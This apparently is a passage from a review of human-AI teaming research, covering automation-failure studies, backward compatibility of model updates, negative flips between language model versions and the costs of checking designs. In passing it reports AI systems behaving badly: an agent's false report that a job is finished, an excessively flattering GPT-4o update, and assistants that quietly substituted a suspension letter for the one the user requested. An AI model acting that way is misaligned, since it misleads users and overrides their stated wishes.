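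The pattern was sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only informed people with automation that helped choose or carry out the action. Tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The −0.90 appears to be the average of two experiments, because the other four didn't measure performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and they advise designers to leave people some part in those choices wherever recovery from a failure matters.

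Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews each worked through procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation. The crews first tested a pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the automated procedure couldn't continue. The same valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and when the reactor shut itself down. Each time, the crew was supposed to close another valve to stop the leak.

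The degree of automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they handled the failure. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation) that the experiment hadn't tested their prediction. In the experiment, a valve in the plant broke, whereas their prediction concerns automation that itself fails or misleads, such as a guidance system that gives a surgeon the wrong position. The awareness measure asked operators which readings had been important, and an operator could answer that without knowing whether a particular valve was open. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and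 performance during a failure. With only eight crews, it might have missed a real effect. The operators also reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time or performance, which partly answers the complaint about the number of crews. They had also argued earlier that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would make results from simple laboratory tasks a poor guide to a control room.

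The two sides were partly studying different events. In the simulator, the automation stopped, and the crew could notice that it had. People get no such signal from a wrong recommendation that looks right, or from an agent's false report that a job is finished. The nuclear results are encouraging about failures that people can see, but designers can learn little from them about hidden ones. Every scenario also included a stuck valve, so it may have surprised crews less in later scenarios, although they still differed widely in whether and when they thought of closing the other valve. A better test would measure the same experts' performance before and after a system unexpectedly misleads them once.

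### Can a better model make a team worse?

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and continues to trust the system on those patients.

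Compatibility is the degree to which an updated model stays correct where the old one was correct. Bansal and colleagues score it as

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 90 right, including only 74 of the original 80. The new model's compatibility is 74 ÷ 80, or 92.5%. Six of its ten errors are in cases where users had learned to trust the old model.

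In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. At these rates, a user who knew exactly where the old model failed would earn $3.20 per 100 cases. If the user kept the same habits after the update, they would accept those six wrong answers and needlessly work through 16 cases that the new model gets right, so their earnings would fall to $2.00. Once they had learned where the new model fails, their earnings would rise to $3.60.

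The update therefore costs $1.20 per 100 cases while the user's habits are out of date, and gains $0.40 per 100 cases afterwards. If relearning takes 100 cases, the user needs another 300 cases to make up the loss. Someone who sees few cases, or whose provider updates the model again before then, may never benefit.

In the experiment, online workers judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The advice failed on objects with certain features, such as blue squares, and workers could learn this from the results. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which the AI might fail only on small blue squares, for example. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects the AI had previously got right. Workers with the compatible update did better than they would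 have with no update, while those with the incompatible one did worse. Their performance later levelled out again, so the incompatible update might have proved beneficial in a longer game.

Ordinary training does little to stop an updated model from making errors that the old one didn't. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital. The second model was better overall in every comparison, but its compatibility with the first, meaning the share of cases the first got right that the second also got right, ranged from 76% down to 40%. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is probably a bigger jump than most updates involve, so these scores may be unusually low.

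Their remedy is to make new errors cost more during training. If L is the usual penalty for a poor prediction, the new model minimises

L + λ × D

where D equals L if the old model got that example right and 0 if it didn't. With λ set to 2, an error on a case that the old model got right counts three times as much as any other error. In tests on the three datasets, the developers could gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger sacrifice.

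The penalty treats every new error alike, although an error matters less to a user who never relied on the model for that kind of case. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. In one test, which treated six family roles in a dataset as different users, choosing a method for each user improved the trade-off for all six. The gains ranged from about 4% for two roles to about 60% for another, and some individual methods made the trade-off worse for particular roles.

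### What changes between versions of a language model?

Language model researchers call an answer that goes from right to wrong after an update a "negative flip". On an unchanged test, the share of previously correct answers that flip is 100% minus the compatibility score, or 7.5% in the example of 100 cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* counted flips between versions of small open models. On a set of programming problems, the older models solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those, so each update lost at least 8% of the problems previously solved. After another update, a model asked which animal is loudest answered the howler monkey instead of the blue whale. The flips weren't just on the questions that were hardest for the old model, so a user couldn't protect against them just by double-checking difficult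 cases.

Instructions written for one version can also work badly with the next. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive models with the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage is to a search query. With one set of instructions, exact agreement with human graders on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. With another set, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. Whether the update improved agreement therefore depended on the instructions, which in effect record a developer's mental model of the system.

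Yu and colleagues also found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but they measured a 5.7% regression rate, meaning judgements that went from right to wrong. Randomness is unlikely to explain changes like these, because repeated runs of the related Gemini Flash models gave almost identical overall scores.

Flips can occur even if the language model stays the same. Many products first search a collection of documents and then have the model answer from what the search finds. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures which queries get worse when a developer replaces the search component.

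*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises two ways to reduce negative flips. Developers can train the new model to preserve the old one's correct answers, as Bansal and colleagues did, or keep the old model's answers available and choose between the two versions case by case. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested the second approach by using the old model for cases that seemed likely to flip. This works only while the old model is available, and it needs data from inside the models, which users of a commercial service usually can't see.

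A compatibility score treats each answer as either right or wrong, so it misses changes of manner. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days (*Disrupted Companionship*, 2026). When the companion service Character.AI introduced a new model, users complained that their characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) objects that users typically can't decline such changes. But letting everyone keep the old behaviour would also preserve its faults, and some users might have kept the flattering GPT-4o.

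It can also be unclear what an update should be compatible with. In interviews reported in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), regular users of language models didn't keep a stable mental model of them. One participant thought of the model as a calculator because treating it as an independent collaborator would have broken academic norms. Developers can't preserve expectations that change from one task to the next, even though they can preserve the old version's correct answers.

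A new model may also prompt some users to explore again, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* suggests from a study of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If so, an obvious version change has an advantage over a silent one, because it prompts people to find out what the system now does.

### When is constant readiness worth the time?

A design that keeps people ready for failures slows down the tasks in which nothing fails. The following figures are illustrative. With a fast design, each task takes a person 1 minute, and the person catches 30% of the AI's failures. With a checked design, each task takes 3 minutes, and the person catches 80%. Every missed failure costs 600 minutes. For either design,

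average time = minutes per task + failure rate × share missed × 600

| Share of tasks in which the AI fails | Fast design | Checked design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8 min | 3.2 min |
| 0.67% | 3.8 min | 3.8 min |
| 1% | 5.2 min | 4.2 min |
| 2% | 9.4 min | 5.4 min |

The checked design takes 2 more minutes per task and catches another 50% of failures. It therefore saves time once the failure rate exceeds

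2 ÷ (0.5 × 600) ≈ 0.67%

or about one task in 150.

This calculation assumes that people catch the same share of failures no matter how rare failures are. But people watch a reliable system less closely, a problem that the National Academies committee, following Mica Endsley, calls the automation conundrum.

Suppose developers reduce the AI's failure rate from 2% to 1%, and people using the checked design then catch only 50% of failures instead of 80%. In 10,000 tasks, missed failures rise from 40 to 50, even though the AI fails half as often. The checked design now averages 6 minutes per task, and the fast design looks better at 5.2 minutes.

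Users of the fast design would probably become less attentive too. If they caught only 10% of failures instead of 30%, the fast design would take 6.4 minutes per task, and the checked design would again be better. The choice depends on the difference between the two designs' catch rates, so a designer needs to measure both at a realistic failure rate. A test with a failure in every fifth task could make the check look much more useful than it will be in actual use.

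Irreversible losses can favour the checked design instead. If a missed failure wastes 60,000 minutes (1,000 hours), the checked design saves time on average once the AI fails in more than one task in 15,000. But an average is a poor guide if a single missed failure could kill a patient or close a company. In 1,000 tasks with a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of missing at least one failure is about 50% with the fast design and 18% with the checked one. An 18% chance of closing the company is still far too high, so the designer has to prevent the AI from taking actions that could cause such a loss, or make those actions reversible, rather than rely on a better check.

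A designer who knows which tasks are likely to fail can require checks only for those tasks. Suppose the overall failure rate is 0.5%, but every failure occurs in the 10% of tasks that involve deleting something. The fast design takes an average of 3.1 minutes per task, and the checked design takes 3.6. Using the checked design only for deletions reduces the average to 1.8 minutes.

That saving depends on failures staying where people expect them. Suppose an update halves the failure rate to 0.25% but spreads the failures evenly over all tasks. Most failures now occur where people hardly check, so the average time rises from 1.8 to about 2.2 minutes. This is the problem of the doctor and her elderly patients again, and it gives developers a reason to report where a new version fails as well as how often.

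### Should an AI partner adapt to its user?

A system that remembers its user's preferences can save time, but the user then has to predict how everything it remembers will affect its behaviour. Two people can type the same instruction and get different results, so a colleague's experience becomes a less reliable guide. A developer who tests the system with a new account may never see the behaviour that appears after months of use.

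*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that give their picture of a user more weight than the user's latest request. In controlled tests, six language models kept positions based on earlier conversations, though they differed in whether and how those positions affected their work. Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people. When the assistant substituted a letter asking for a suspension, 75% of participants sent it, including 11 who said they ultimately wanted to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched their wishes.

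Open resistance is annoying, but it lets the user insist. Substitution is smoother and easier to miss, because the user still gets a finished letter. An assistant could safely use its memory to choose a tone or fill in an address, but it should ask before changing what the letter requests. Some of those who sent the suspension letter may have welcomed it, and an assistant can be useful when it suggests a better option, as long as the user knows it has done so.

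Timing also affects how predictable an adaptive system is. If the system and the user adapt to each other at the same time, each may respond to what the other was doing a moment ago, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Designers could reduce this by letting the system change only between tasks, but it would then respond more slowly when the user's needs change. The National Academies committee cites a recommendation to combine changes the system makes with changes the person makes, taking into account the person's workload and how predictable the automation is.

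### What would strict predictability suppress?

An AI system that gave only the answers its user expected could confirm the user's knowledge but not add to it. Anthis and colleagues make the related point that AI that resembles people may be easier to predict, but if it can answer only the same questions as its user, the two together may do no better on a test than either alone. For example, if a person can answer 70 of 100 questions, an AI that answers the same 70 correctly adds nothing, while one that answers a different 70 correctly, including all 30 that the person misses, could raise the score to 100, provided the person can tell whose answer to use.

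People can accept answers they didn't expect from a system if they can predict how reliable it is. Someone multiplying two long numbers on a calculator, for example, can't predict the result but expects it to be right. Designers of AI partners should therefore aim to help people predict when the system is likely to be right and what it will do with its answer, but they don't need to make the answer itself predictable.

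How a system should treat a surprising answer depends on how long it takes to check. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 20 cases, and the AI is right in 12 of them. Suppressing the AI's answer whenever the user would disagree leaves 12 errors, and overriding the user leaves eight. If the system shows its answer with the evidence, and the user needs three minutes to settle each disagreement correctly, no errors remain, but the checking takes an hour. Showing the evidence is better than suppressing the answer if avoiding an error is worth more than five minutes of the user's time, and better than overriding the user if it is worth more than seven and a half.

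Real users won't settle every disagreement correctly, as the experts who followed an agent's coin flips suggest. But they can examine an unexpected answer before anything happens, whereas an unexpected action may already have done damage. If a coding agent finds an unlikely cause for a fault, it can report it and propose a repair, and the user loses little if the idea is wrong. If the agent immediately rewrites the live database, the user has to have judged the agent correctly beforehand.

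Training for compatibility can also suppress useful surprises, depending on how developers do it. Bansal and colleagues' penalty applies only where the old model was right, so the new model can still differ from it elsewhere. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, which pushes it to repeat the old model's mistakes. The penalty, which they preferred, depends on developers knowing which answers are right, and in GPT-6 Astra's physics test some of the experts' solutions were wrong.
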